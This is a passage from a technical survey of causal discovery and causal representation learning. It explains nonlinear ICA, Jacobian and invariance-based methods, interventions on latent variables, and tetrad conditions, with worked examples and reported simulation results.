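Gaussian noise puts BANG and RCD at a disadvantage because both rely on non-Gaussianity. With exponential noise, BANG scored 0.85 for direct effects under masking and 0.84 under hard interventions, while LinADMG scored 0.76 and 0.62. BANG was also clearly better at finding hidden causes in these two settings. Under scaling, LinADMG still led, slightly for direct effects (0.85 against 0.82) and by more for hidden causes (0.76 against 0.58). RCD was also at a disadvantage because its running time limited it to 300 samples.

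Xu and colleagues ran a harder test on causalAssembly, a simulator built from real production line data. They hid the variables of one station, and in a second version also hid half the variables of the next station, then tried the scaling and Gaussian-cluster methods. Neither scored above 0.09 for direct effects. When they replaced the simulator's nonlinear mechanisms with linear ones but kept the graph, the Gaussian-cluster method reached 0.51 and the scaling method 0.15. Nonlinearity was therefore a large part of the problem, though not all of it.

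### Nonlinear models

In a linear model, we can count hidden causes as extra sources and still identify the mixing matrix. This result does not extend to nonlinear models because it relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which applies only to weighted sums. The proofs that use changing distributions do not apply either, because they begin by writing the sources as a function of the observations. If dose and recovery are nonlinear functions of three sources, a curve of different source values generally produces the same pair of observations, so no such function exists.

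The alternative is to keep one noise term per observed variable and let the noise terms be dependent, as LinADMG does. The mixing function can then be invertible. Independently modulated component analysis, which Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues proposed in 2020, identifies such latent variables if their joint density in environment τ has the form

log p_τ(s) = b(s) + Σ λ_τᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ) − log Z_τ.

The function b can include dependence from hidden common causes. Because b is the same in every environment, it cancels as before and leaves a linear mixture of the functions qᵢ(sᵢ). Linear ICA cannot separate this mixture when the sources are dependent. But the iVAE argument that avoids a final round of ICA relies on the shapes of these functions rather than their independence, so it still works under the same conditions.

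The formula allows a different kind of change from LinADMG's scaling. Scaling two Gaussian noise terms leaves their correlation unchanged. Independent modulation can change the correlation because it fixes the off-diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix but changes the diagonal. For example, if the matrix's diagonal entries are both 2 and its off-diagonal entries are 1, the correlation is −0.5. Raising one diagonal entry to 8 weakens it to −0.25. Neither model generally covers a hospital with sicker patients, where the distribution of the hidden cause changes.

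*Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (Burauel, Eberhardt and Besserve, 2024) requires neither environments nor labels, but the hidden cause must be discrete. Suppose every patient has either a mild or a severe illness, coded as −1 and 1. The other noise is Gaussian, and the equations are those of the severity model. A scatter plot of dose and recovery then contains two clusters, centred at (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The line between the centres has slope −0.5 because severity affects both variables. Severity is constant within each cluster, so the slope within a cluster is the true effect, 0.5. We don't observe which patients belong to which cluster, but the data determine the two Gaussian distributions.

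Burauel and colleagues extend this to nonlinear effects. They assume that X causes Y, with X = f_X(Z_X) and Y = f_Y(X, Z_Y), and that both functions are continuous and piecewise affine. The function f_X must be invertible, and for any fixed X, different values of Z_Y must give different values of Y. Within each cluster, Z_X and Z_Y are independent Gaussians. The proof has three steps:

1. By the theorem of Kivva and colleagues, the data determine (Z_X, Z_Y) up to an affine map. Since Z_Y does not affect X, the recovered Z_X cannot contain any of the true Z_Y.
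2. The recovered Z_Y could still contain some of Z_X. But the two would then be correlated within a cluster, which the model forbids if Z_X varies in every direction in at least one cluster.
3. The data therefore determine Z_Y and f_Y up to an affine map of Z_Y alone. This ambiguity has no effect on predictions about Y.

To predict the average result of setting X to x, we compute f_Y(x, Z_Y) for the recovered values of Z_Y and average over their whole distribution. In the medicine example, this predicts the average recovery if everyone received the same dose, with the actual mix of mild and severe cases. Averaging the recoveries of only the patients who received a high dose would count too many severe cases.

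Burauel and colleagues estimate the effect with a normalising flow, a neural network made of invertible steps, because it can maximise the likelihood exactly. The variational autoencoders they tried did not recover the exact effect even for one linear cause and one outcome.

The analyst must also know that the dose affects recovery and not the reverse, and the discrete variable has to account for all the confounding. If age also affected both dose and recovery and varied continuously among the severe cases, the slope within that cluster would be biased too.

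## Translating nonlinear ICA into causal graphs among observed variables

LiNGAM finds a causal graph by treating the noise terms of a linear model as the sources in ICA. The same approach works for nonlinear models, as long as no hidden common causes make the noise terms dependent.

### From structural equations to a mixing function

Take the model

X₁ := S₁

X₂ := X₁³ + S₂

with independent noise terms S₁ and S₂. Substituting the first equation into the second gives x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁³ + s₂, which has the form x = f(s). In a larger acyclic model we substitute in causal order, and each variable becomes a function of its own noise and the noise of its direct and indirect causes.

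*Causal Mosaic* (2020) calls a causal model analyzable if it has a differentiable and invertible f of this kind. Different noise values must then produce different values of a variable when its causes are fixed. The equation X₂ := X₁ + S₂² does not meet this condition, because S₂ and −S₂ give the same X₂.

The translation alone doesn't determine the causal direction, because the Darmois construction lets us write any two variables in this form in either direction. One remedy is to restrict the form of the equations. Hyvärinen and colleagues review several models that do this, including the additive noise model, X₂ := m(X₁) + S₂. An equation of this kind generally doesn't fit in the reverse direction. The cubic example belongs to this class, but X₂ := X₁²S₂ + arctan(S₂) does not. The methods below allow both equations, but they need several environments in which the noise distributions change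 and the equations stay the same.

### Four independence tests

Monti, Zhang and Hyvärinen (2019), in *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA*, find the causal direction between two variables in two steps. They first recover the noise terms by time-contrastive learning, with the environments as segments. They then test each observed variable for independence from each recovered noise term. If X₁ causes X₂, the correct results are:

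| | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | dependent | independent |
| X₂ | dependent | dependent |

X₁ is independent of S₂ because S₂ enters only the equation for X₂. ICA may return the noise terms in the wrong order, which swaps the columns, but the single "independent" entry stays in the row of the cause. If neither variable influences the other, two entries are "independent" and the procedure identifies no cause.

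Monti and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from at least three environments, the procedure identifies the correct cause with probability 1 − α, where α is the significance level of the tests. Some error remains because a test at the 5 per cent level can reject a true independence 5 per cent of the time, however large the sample.

Monti and colleagues also had to adapt the last step of time-contrastive learning, which uses linear ICA to separate a remaining mixture. If both noise terms happen to have high variance in the same environments, they are dependent in the pooled data, even though they are independent within each environment. This is a real risk when there are few environments, so their version of linear ICA models how the distributions change between environments.

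If the analyst already knows that one of the variables causes the other, there is no need for a yes-or-no test. Monti and colleagues instead match each noise term to a variable and compute

R = I(X₂, S₁) − I(X₁, S₂),

where I is mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables. A positive R favours X₁ as the cause.

In their 2019 simulations, with 512 observations per environment, every method they compared identified the cause accurately when the equations were linear and did worse as the equations became more nonlinear, though their own method did best on the nonlinear equations. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, describes these results as no better than random for nonlinear equations, even with two variables. That seems too harsh, because the four tests can be inconclusive, whereas a random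 guess always gives a direction. The measure R, which also always gives a direction, scored clearly higher than the tests.

With d variables the procedure would need d² tests, and correcting for that many reduces the power of each one. Hidden common causes are a more basic obstacle because they make the noise terms dependent. X₁ is then no longer independent of S₂, and all four entries in the table become "dependent". Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the direction can still be identifiable if the dependence between the noise terms is the same in every environment, but the analyst would need a different method to find it, perhaps a likelihood ratio.

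### Reading the graph from the Jacobian

*Jacobian-based Causal Discovery with Nonlinear ICA* (Reizinger, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses no independence tests and handles more than two variables. The idea is to solve each structural equation for its noise term. In the cubic example, this gives S₁ = X₁ and S₂ = X₂ − X₁³. In general, Sᵢ is a function of only Xᵢ and the direct causes of Xᵢ.

Let g be the inverse of f, and let J(x) be the Jacobian of g. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which Sᵢ changes with Xⱼ when the other observed variables stay fixed. For i ≠ j, this entry is zero if Xⱼ is not a direct cause of Xᵢ. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, the converse also holds, so the nonzero off-diagonal entries of J give the edges of the causal graph. In a linear model, J is the matrix I − B that LiNGAM uses.

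It matters that J belongs to the inverse map. For the chain X₁ := S₁, X₂ := aX₁ + S₂, X₃ := bX₂ + S₃, the two Jacobians are:

| Row | Jacobian of f | Jacobian of g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (a, 1, 0) | (−a, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (ab, b, 1) | (0, −b, 1) |

The entry ab is the indirect effect of X₁ on X₃. The corresponding entry in the Jacobian of g is zero because the graph has no arrow from X₁ to X₃.

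Any nonlinear ICA theorem that identifies the noise terms up to order and a smooth invertible distortion of each term also identifies the graph. Distorting a noise term multiplies a whole row of J by a non-zero number, which leaves the zeros in place. The rows may also be out of order, but the absence of cycles determines the correct order, as in LiNGAM.

In the cubic example, J(x) has the rows

(1, 0)

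(−3x₁², 1).

At x₁ = 1 the lower-left entry is −3, which correctly indicates an arrow from X₁ to X₂. At x₁ = 0 the entry is zero, and anyone who looked only there would conclude that X₁ has no effect on X₂. J is faithful at a point if every entry that is zero there is zero everywhere, so here it is faithful at every point except those with x₁ = 0. An analyst who knows g everywhere can look at another point. With estimated functions, points near x₁ = 0 can also mislead, because at x₁ = 0.1 the entry is only −0.03 and a small error can hide it.

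Reizinger and colleagues could scale their method to only ten variables with the ICA algorithms available in 2023. Montagna notes that, in Reizinger's experiments, 60 per cent of the runs with five variables settled on a causal order, but only 27 per cent of the runs with ten variables did.

### Two further environments for the whole graph

Using nonlinear ICA to find the causal graph requires meeting the conditions for nonlinear ICA. If each noise term has one changing parameter, the theorem behind time-contrastive learning needs n + 1 environments for n variables. Montagna observed that fewer are enough to find the graph, because this takes only the zero pattern of J at one faithful point, while ICA has to recover a function everywhere. With Gaussian noise, a base environment and two others are enough for any number of variables.

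The proof compares second derivatives of the log-density:

1. In environment e, log p_e(x) = Σ log p_eᵢ(gᵢ(x)) + log|det J(x)|. Differentiating twice gives a matrix H_e(x) with three parts. The first is JᵀD_eJ, where D_e is diagonal and contains the second derivatives of the noise log-densities. Another contains their first derivatives, and the last comes from the determinant.
2. Choose the point x* at which every noise term equals its mean. A Gaussian density peaks at its mean, so the first derivatives are zero there and their part vanishes.
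3. Subtract H_e from H₀. The determinant is the same in both environments and cancels. This leaves M_e = JᵀΩ_eJ, where Ω_e is diagonal and its entries are 1/(variance in environment e) − 1/(variance in environment 0).
4. Two further environments give M₁ and M₂, and M₁⁻¹M₂ = J⁻¹(Ω₁⁻¹Ω₂)J. If the diagonal entries of Ω₁⁻¹Ω₂ all differ, the rows of J are the left eigenvectors of this matrix, and they are unique up to order and scale.
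5. The absence of cycles determines the order of the rows, and the zeros of J give the graph.

The analyst can find x* without knowing the noise terms because, if every variance changes, x* is the only point where the gradients of log p₀ and log p_e agree.

For the cubic example, let S₁ have mean 1 and S₂ mean 0, so that x* = (1, 1) and J has the rows (1, 0) and (−3, 1). Suppose the variances change as follows:

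| Environment | Variance of S₁ | Variance of S₂ | Diagonal of Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1, 2 |

From the data, the analyst obtains M₁ with rows (10, −3) and (−3, 1), and M₂ with rows (19, −6) and (−6, 2). Then M₁⁻¹M₂ has rows (1, 0) and (−3, 2). Multiplying this matrix from the left by (1, 0) gives (1, 0) again, and multiplying it from the left by (−3, 1) gives (−6, 2), which is twice (−3, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (−3, 1) are the two rows of J. Only (−3, 1) has a non-zero second entry, so it belongs to X₂. Its first entry is also non-zero, so X₁ is a cause of X₂.

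If S₁ had mean 0 instead, x* would be (0, 0), where J equals the identity matrix. The analyst would then miss the arrow and could not move to a better point, because the argument works only at x*.

The theorem assumes that:

- the graph has no cycles, no hidden common causes exist, and f is smooth with a smooth inverse;
- the noise terms are Gaussian, and their variances change between environments but their means do not;
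- every variance changes in both further environments, and the diagonal entries of Ω₁⁻¹Ω₂ all differ;
- J is faithful at x*.

If the variances change by randomly chosen factors, the third condition holds with probability 1. But it requires every noise term to change, which is a strong assumption for a large system. The Gaussian assumption is stronger than necessary, because the argument requires only a point where the first derivatives of all the noise log-densities are zero in every environment. A distribution with a fixed peak could therefore work, but an exponential distribution has no such point.

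Montagna tested the method on pairs of variables with 2,000 samples per environment. With three environments, it nearly always found the causal direction for three nonlinear equations that the usual restricted models do not cover. One of them, X₂ := S₁² + arctan(S₁)S₂ + S₁S₂³, is not strictly invertible, since X₂ is 0 for every S₂ when S₁ = 0. The method generally failed when the noise followed a gamma distribution without a peak of this kind. With a peaked gamma distribution and more environments, it found the right direction about 80 per cent of the time in most settings, even though the peak moved between environments.

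The method performed much worse on larger graphs. For linear Gaussian models with three environments and ten variables, the estimated causal order contradicted about 75 per cent fewer arrows than a random order. With 50 variables, it contradicted 30 per cent fewer. Since a random order contradicts half the arrows on average, the estimated order still contradicted roughly 35 per cent of them in the 50-variable graphs. With nonlinear equations, the improvement over a random order was 25 to 30 per cent for five variables, and for ten variables the method did no better than chance. Montagna built the algorithm to check the theorem, and it relies on second derivatives of a density, which are hard to estimate in many dimensions.

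### The 2026 follow-up

In May 2026 Montagna and Locatello, in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (2026), removed the Gaussian assumption. They use first derivatives and look for a sink, a variable that causes none of the others. Let Δ_e be the gradient of log p₀(x) − log p_e(x). The determinant cancels again. If Xᵢ is a sink, it appears in the formula for Sᵢ and for no other noise term, so

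Δ_eᵢ = (∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ) × (a function of sᵢ that depends on e).

The unknown derivative is the same in both further environments, so for a sink the ratio Δ₁ᵢ/Δ₂ᵢ depends only on sᵢ and is independent of the other observed variables. For a variable that is not a sink, the ratio normally contains other noise terms and is dependent on some other variable. The analyst finds a sink, removes it and repeats the search among the remaining variables until the causal order is complete. Standard methods then give the arrows.

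This also repairs the cubic example with mean-zero noise. With the variances in the table above, the ratio for X₂ is the constant ½, and the ratio for X₁ is

(1 − 3s₁s₂)/(1 − 6s₁s₂).

The constant is independent of X₁, while the second ratio is a function of both noise terms and is statistically dependent on X₂, so X₂ is the sink. The zero in J at x₁ = 0 is not a problem because the method uses the whole distribution. The method still requires a version of faithfulness for the ratios, a change in every noise term, and no hidden common causes.

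Montagna and Locatello also prove that the same three environments identify f itself, up to a distortion of each source. This narrows the gap Montagna had described between causal discovery and ICA. General nonlinear ICA needs more environments because it allows mixing functions that do not come from an acyclic causal model.

The Darmois construction shows why knowing the causal order is valuable. If X₁ causes X₂ and nothing hidden affects both, the percentile of X₂ among cases with the same X₁ is a distorted version of the noise term S₂. An analyst who knows the causal order knows to start the construction from X₁.

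Knowing f up to such distortions is enough to answer counterfactual questions about a single case. If we observe X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 3 in the cubic model, S₂ must be 2, so X₂ would have been 2 if X₁ had been 0. A model that represents the noise as S₂³ = 8 gives the same answer. Montagna and Locatello warn that such a strong conclusion depends heavily on assuming no cycles and no hidden common causes.

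Their simulations used 3,000 samples in each of three environments and a mixture of linear and randomly generated nonlinear equations. The estimated order contradicted about 10 per cent of the arrows in graphs with three variables and 30 per cent in graphs with 20. LiNGAM and three other methods designed for single datasets did no better than a random order. This is a clear advance on the 2025 algorithm for nonlinear models, but all the simulated noise was Gaussian, so the experiments did not test the theorem's main extension.

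These two proofs, like those for nonlinear ICA, do not extend to nonlinear models in which hidden common causes add sources. Montagna notes that with hidden common causes, the matrices Ω would no longer be diagonal.

### Exchangeable data

All these methods pool data from several environments, so the samples are not independent draws from one distribution. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo et al., 2025) uses this fact to put ICA, causal discovery and CRL in one framework. It assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as samples drawn independently given a random parameter. Each environment corresponds to one draw of that parameter.

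In this framework, a cause-effect pair has two parameters, one for the distribution of the cause and one for the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect. Cause variability means that the first parameter changes between environments, and mechanism variability means that the second does. An earlier theorem, *Causal de Finetti* (2022), required both to change. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues show that either change alone is enough to determine the causal direction.

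For example, suppose each country is an environment and we have altitude and temperature readings from two weather stations in the same country.

With cause variability, some countries are mountainous and others flat, but altitude affects temperature in the same way everywhere. If we know one station's altitude, the altitude of a second station in the same country doesn't help us predict the first station's temperature any better. But if we know the first station's temperature, the second station's temperature still helps us guess the first station's altitude, because it suggests whether the country is mountainous. This asymmetry shows that altitude is the cause.

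The same asymmetry appears with mechanism variability, where altitudes have the same distribution in every country but some countries are warmer than others at any given altitude. Once we know the first station's altitude, the second station's altitude doesn't help us predict the first station's temperature. But if the first station is cool and the second is hot, the country is probably warm, so the first station is probably high up.

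The two parameters have to vary independently. If mountainous countries also tended to have colder climates at every altitude, the second station's altitude would help predict the first station's temperature, and the asymmetry could disappear. Latitude, for example, might influence both parameters, making it a hidden common cause at the level of environments.

Time-contrastive learning is a case of cause variability because the sources (the causes) vary, while the function that mixes them into recordings (the effects) stays fixed. We can sometimes describe the same data as mechanism variability. If environment e multiplies the sources by a diagonal matrix L_e, the recordings are f(L_e s), so we can also treat the sources as unchanged and the mixing function as f∘L_e. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues call this a duality. It covers separate changes to each source before a fixed mixture, but not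 speakers moving closer together, because that changes the mixing itself. In CRL, the parameters of the mechanisms among the latent variables vary, while a fixed function turns those variables into observations.

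## Linear mixtures of causally related latent variables

In LiNGAM, the observed variables are the causal variables. CRL starts from mixtures of them. In the linear version, the latent variables z cause one another, and an unknown matrix G mixes them into the observations x:

z = Bz + e

x = Gz

The matrix B contains the direct effects among the latent variables, and the noise terms e are independent of one another.

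### Why ICA does not determine the graph

Solving the first equation for z and substituting gives

x = G(I − B)⁻¹e = Me.

This is an ordinary linear mixture with the noise terms as sources. If at most one of them is Gaussian and the columns of G are linearly independent, ICA recovers M up to the order and scale of its columns. But it does not recover the two factors, G and (I − B)⁻¹. For any other acyclic matrix of effects B′, we can set G′ = M(I − B′). Then G′(I − B′)⁻¹ = M, so the new model produces the same observations from the same noise terms. LiNGAM avoids this problem because its G is the identity matrix.

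For example, let z₁ cause z₂ with strength 2, and let x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂. The rows of M are then (1, 0) and (3, 1), so x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = 3e₁ + e₂. Three causal models give these same observations:

| Latent model | Mixing |
|---|---|
| z₁ = e₁, z₂ = 2z₁ + e₂ | x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂ |
| z₁ = e₁, z₂ = e₂ | x₁ = z₁, x₂ = 3z₁ + z₂ |
| z₁ = z₂ + e₁, z₂ = e₂ | x₁ = z₁ − z₂, x₂ = 3z₁ − 2z₂ |

In the second model, neither latent variable influences the other. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) points out that a model with independent latent variables always fits a single dataset of this kind, so a good ICA fit is not evidence that the latent variables are causally unrelated.

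### What a perfect intervention reveals

The inverse of M recovers the noise terms from the observations. In the example, its rows are (1, 0) and (−3, 1), so e₁ = x₁ and e₂ = x₂ − 3x₁. In general, M⁻¹ = (I − B)G⁻¹, and row i depends only on G and the equation of zᵢ. An intervention on zᵢ therefore changes only row i.

Suppose an experiment removes the effect of z₁ on z₂. ICA on the new data gives the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Since z₂ now consists only of its own noise, the changed row, (−1, 1), gives z₂ = x₂ − x₁. The mixing is the same in both datasets, so this formula also holds in the original one.

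The row changed direction, so z₂ must have had a cause, which can only be z₁. There are no cycles, so z₁ has no cause and equals its own noise, x₁. The old row then gives the causal link:

e₂ = x₂ − 3x₁ = z₂ − 2z₁.

The number 2 depends on the units of the latent variables. If we measured z₂ in units half as large, the effect would be 4. The data therefore determine which effects are zero, but not the size of any individual non-zero effect.

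An intervention on z₁ would have been less useful. It changes the distribution of e₁ but not the direction of any row, so the model without a causal link would still fit both datasets.

### One intervention for each latent variable

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proved that data from one perfect intervention on each latent variable, and data without interventions, together determine the latent graph, the effects and G, up to the order and scale of the latent variables. The analyst does not need to know which variable each intervention targets. There must be at least as many observed variables as latent ones.

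They also proved that d latent variables need d interventions in the worst case. If the only variable without an intervention has causes but no effects, we can replace it with its own noise term and adjust G to compensate, without changing the distribution of any dataset. In the example, this replaces z₂ with e₂. If the causal variables were observed directly, d − 1 interventions would be enough, so the unknown mixing requires one more.

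The theorem uses only covariances, so it covers Gaussian noise, for which ICA fails. If we scale each row rᵢ of M⁻¹ so that its noise term has variance 1, the inverse covariance matrix of the observations is the sum of the matrices rᵢrᵢᵀ. An intervention changes one term of this sum. If the target has no causes, the intervention only rescales its row, so the inverse covariance matrix changes by a matrix of rank 1. Otherwise, the change has rank 2.

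If both noise terms in the example have variance 1, the inverse covariance matrix has rows (10, −3) and (−3, 1). An intervention that raises the variance of z₁ to 4 changes only the top-left entry, from 10 to 9.25. The difference has rank 1, so z₁ has no causes and is proportional to x₁. Once we know the direction of the first row, we can subtract its contribution from the matrices with and without the intervention on z₂. This leaves the row (−1, 1) with the intervention and (−3, 1) without it. In a larger graph, the algorithm next looks for a variable whose causes it has already found, and repeats this until it has found every variable.

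With Gaussian noise, we need the intervention on z₁ to identify the model. If every noise term has variance 1 with and without the intervention on z₂, an alternative model with z₁ = x₂ − 2x₁ and z₂ = x₂ also reproduces both covariance matrices. Squires and colleagues suspected this kind of ambiguity from preliminary computations. If the noise is non-Gaussian, the ambiguity disappears here, because the alternative model's noise terms, e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, are dependent.

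The ranks also provide a partial check on the assumptions. If an intervention changes two latent variables at once, the difference can have a rank above 2. However, a rank of 2 or less does not prove that the intervention had only one target.

The causal relations among the latent variables do not have to be linear. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, proved that one perfect intervention per latent variable is enough for identification under any latent causal model if the mixing is linear. They replaced the inverse covariance matrix with the score, the gradient of the log-density. An intervention changes only the components of the latent score that correspond to the target and its direct causes.

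Squires and colleagues tested their method on random models with five latent and ten observed variables, and its errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They also ran what they call an exploratory analysis of about 90,000 lung cancer cells carrying 83 different mutations of the gene KRAS, treating each mutation as an intervention on one latent variable. Several mutations known to drive cancer targeted highly connected latent variables, and five of the latent variables were associated with the survival of lung cancer patients. Squires and colleagues then simulated data from a model fitted to some of the same cells. The effects were smaller than in their other simulations, so they used between one million and 100 million samples, far more than the real dataset contains.

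### More latent variables than observations

If there are more latent variables than observed ones, M has no inverse and the argument about its rows fails. Leyes Carreno and colleagues instead use the columns of M, which overcomplete ICA can identify when the noise is non-Gaussian. In the example, the intervention on z₂ reduces the contribution of e₁ to x₂ from 3 to 1, so the other 2 must have passed through z₂. Since one unit of z₂ adds 1 to x₂, one unit of z₁ must have added 2 to z₂.

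The same division gives every total effect in a larger model. Leyes Carreno and colleagues use this to prove that one perfect intervention per latent variable is still sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, for any numbers of latent and observed variables, provided there are at least two of each. They assume that all the noise terms are non-Gaussian and that the mixing matrix and the effects take no exceptional values. Covariances alone are not enough in this setting, even if the latent variables are independent. A hidden common cause of two latent variables counts as another latent variable, so it may need an intervention of its own.

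ICA returns the columns of the mixing matrix in a different order and with different signs for each dataset, so the analyst has to match them. When the columns are matched correctly, the difference between the two mixing matrices has rank 1. Leyes Carreno and colleagues' algorithm tries every combination of order and signs, which means 645,120 combinations for seven latent variables.

In their 2024 simulations with five observed variables, the algorithm always found the correct graph for up to five latent variables. With six or seven, the median error was about 4, where a missing or extra arrow counts as 1 and a reversed arrow as 2. When they gave the algorithm the exact mixing matrices, it made no such errors, so the errors came from estimating the overcomplete mixing matrix, which was also the main difficulty in causal discovery with hidden common causes.

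### Soft interventions

A soft intervention is easier to carry out but much less informative. Suppose the experiment only weakens the effect of z₁ on z₂ from 2 to 1. The second row of M⁻¹ then changes from (−3, 1) to (−2, 1). This change fits z₂ = x₂ − x₁, with an effect that fell from 2 to 1, but it also fits z₂ = x₂, with an effect that fell from 3 to 2. In general, z₂ = x₂ − cx₁ fits for almost any number c, with effects 3 − c and 2 − c. Further soft interventions on z₂ do not help, because each one adds another unknown effect that depends on c. Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that no number of soft interventions identifies all the parameters of a linear model with causal links.

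A perfect intervention determines c because it sets the new effect to zero. An analyst who mistakes the soft intervention for a perfect one would conclude that z₂ = x₂ − 2x₁ and that the effect is 1. This model fits both datasets exactly, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from the data and has to know from how the experiment was done whether the intervention removed the whole effect.

The graph is also harder to recover. With one soft intervention per latent variable, the covariances determine which latent variables influence which others, but not whether the influence is direct. For example, Squires and colleagues show that the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃ can fit the same data as the same chain with an added arrow z₁ → z₃.

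Non-Gaussian noise sometimes makes it possible to rule out a few graphs. For four variables, eight graphs contain the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → z₄, with or without extra arrows from earlier to later variables. If z₁ directly affects z₃ or z₄, Leyes Carreno and colleagues can rule out the two graphs in which z₁ acts only through z₂. If z₁ acts only through z₂, all eight graphs fit.

Nonlinear causal relations make soft interventions more informative. In a linear model, the score changes caused by an intervention lie in at most two directions, however many causes the target has, whereas in a nonlinear model each direct cause can add its own direction. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) showed that soft interventions determine the whole latent graph if the mixing is linear and the causal relations are sufficiently nonlinear.

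### Environments that change everything

Targeting a single latent variable is hard while the latent variables are still unknown. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) therefore allows every effect to change in every environment, as long as the graph and the mixing matrix stay the same.

The row of M⁻¹ for a latent variable with m direct causes combines m + 1 rows of G⁻¹. If the effects vary enough across environments, the different versions of this row span m + 1 dimensions, which reveals the number of direct causes. A single soft intervention provides only two versions, so it cannot distinguish one direct cause from several.

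Jin and Syrgkanis prove that d sufficiently varied environments determine the graph among d latent variables exactly. Each variable may stay mixed with any direct cause that also directly affects everything the variable directly affects. In the example, z₂ affects no other latent variable, so z₁ is such a cause, and c remains unknown. If each environment changes only one equation, the number of environments needed in the worst case grows in proportion to d², because each equation has to change often enough by itself.

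The LiNGCReL algorithm runs ICA in each environment, then matches the noise terms across environments by their distributions. The noise terms must therefore have different distributions from each other, and each distribution must stay the same in all environments. These requirements are hard to meet if, for example, each environment is a laboratory with its own measuring devices.

### Ordering, pruning and disentanglement

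*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) removed both requirements with an algorithm called CREATOR, first released in 2025. The algorithm still needs at least d sufficiently varied environments and at least as many observed variables as latent ones, and it allows at most one Gaussian noise term. The analyst must also know d.

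We can follow its three steps in the example, with an effect of 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

1. **Ordering.** ICA returns the rows (1, 0) and (−3, 1) in the first environment, and (1, 0) and (−2, 1) in the second. CREATOR applies each row to the data from both environments and tests whether the result is independent of what remains of the observations after regressing them on it. The row (−3, 1) passes in the first environment, where it gives e₂, but fails in the second, where it gives e₂ − e₁. Only (1, 0) passes in both, so x₁ is a latent variable without causes. CREATOR removes its influence by regression and repeats the search, which gives the causal order and matches the noise terms across environments.
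2. **Pruning.** The remaining latent variable is x₂ plus an unknown multiple of x₁. If we take x₂ itself, the noise term e₂ is x₂ − 3x₁ in the first environment and x₂ − 2x₁ in the second. The coefficient of x₁ changes relative to that of x₂, so CREATOR keeps the arrow z₁ → z₂. Without a causal link, e₂ would be x₂ − x₁ in both environments, and CREATOR would delete the arrow.
3. **Disentanglement.** CREATOR uses the graph to remove as many causes as possible from each recovered variable. In the example there is nothing more to remove.

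Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, these steps recover as much as Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem guarantees. They compared CREATOR with LiNGCReL on models with two, three, five and seven latent variables, using 50 random models for each number of latent variables and 1,000 samples per environment. CREATOR recovered both the graph and the latent variables more accurately, even when the noise met LiNGCReL's stricter requirements.

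They also tested both algorithms on language models. They had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write stories as news, fairy tales and plain texts, and treated the three styles as environments. They fed the stories to six other models and used the last hidden states as observations. They assumed the latent variables were each story's background, condition and ending, with arrows from every earlier part to every later one. CREATOR found 15 of the 18 expected arrows across the six models, and LiNGCReL found 8.

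This is weak evidence that the recovered variables are real. The expected graph comes from common sense, and Chen and colleagues labelled the recovered variables by how well keywords for the three parts predicted them. The expected graph also contains every possible arrow, so the test cannot show whether an algorithm adds false ones. An algorithm that found the right order and never removed an arrow would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept.

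### Restricted measurements

Without interventions or several environments, the analyst can restrict G instead. The rival matrix G′ = M(I − B′) usually has non-zero entries where G has zeros, so knowing something about G's zeros can rule out G′.

A common assumption is that some observed variables depend on only one latent variable. Moran and Aragam call them anchor features, and other researchers call them pure children. This assumption is natural for questionnaires, whose designers try to write several questions about each trait. Suppose that a teacher's workload z₁ affects exhaustion z₂, with z₂ = 2z₁ + e₂, and that two questions measure each of them:

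x₁ = z₁ + n₁, x₂ = z₁ + n₂

x₃ = z₂ + n₃, x₄ = z₂ + n₄

The n terms are independent measurement errors, and z₁ and e₂ have variance 1. The analyst does not know which questions belong together but can tell from the covariances. The four covariances between {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄} all equal 2, so they form a matrix with determinant 0. If we pair the questions wrongly, as {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}, the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5), and its determinant is 1. Spearman used zero-determinant constraints like this, called tetrad conditions, in 1904.

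In *Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang describes a generalisation to hierarchies, where some latent variables affect only other latent variables. The rank of the covariance matrix between two groups of variables gives the smallest number of variables that separate the groups. For linear models, the graph can be recovered if every set of k latent variables that act together has at least k + 1 pure children and another k + 1 neighbours.

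Non-Gaussian noise makes it possible to tell whether workload causes exhaustion or the reverse, which cannot be determined from covariances. The test combines x₁ and x₃, one question about each trait, so that the result is uncorrelated with x₂, the other question about workload. This gives 2x₁ − x₃ = 2n₁ − e₂ − n₃, which is fully independent of x₂. The combination uncorrelated with x₄, the other question about exhaustion, is 5x₁ − 2x₃. It still contains z₁ and e₂, which also enter x₄, so it and x₄ are dependent by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. We can infer from this asymmetry that workload is the cause. Zhang calls this test the generalised independent noise condition.

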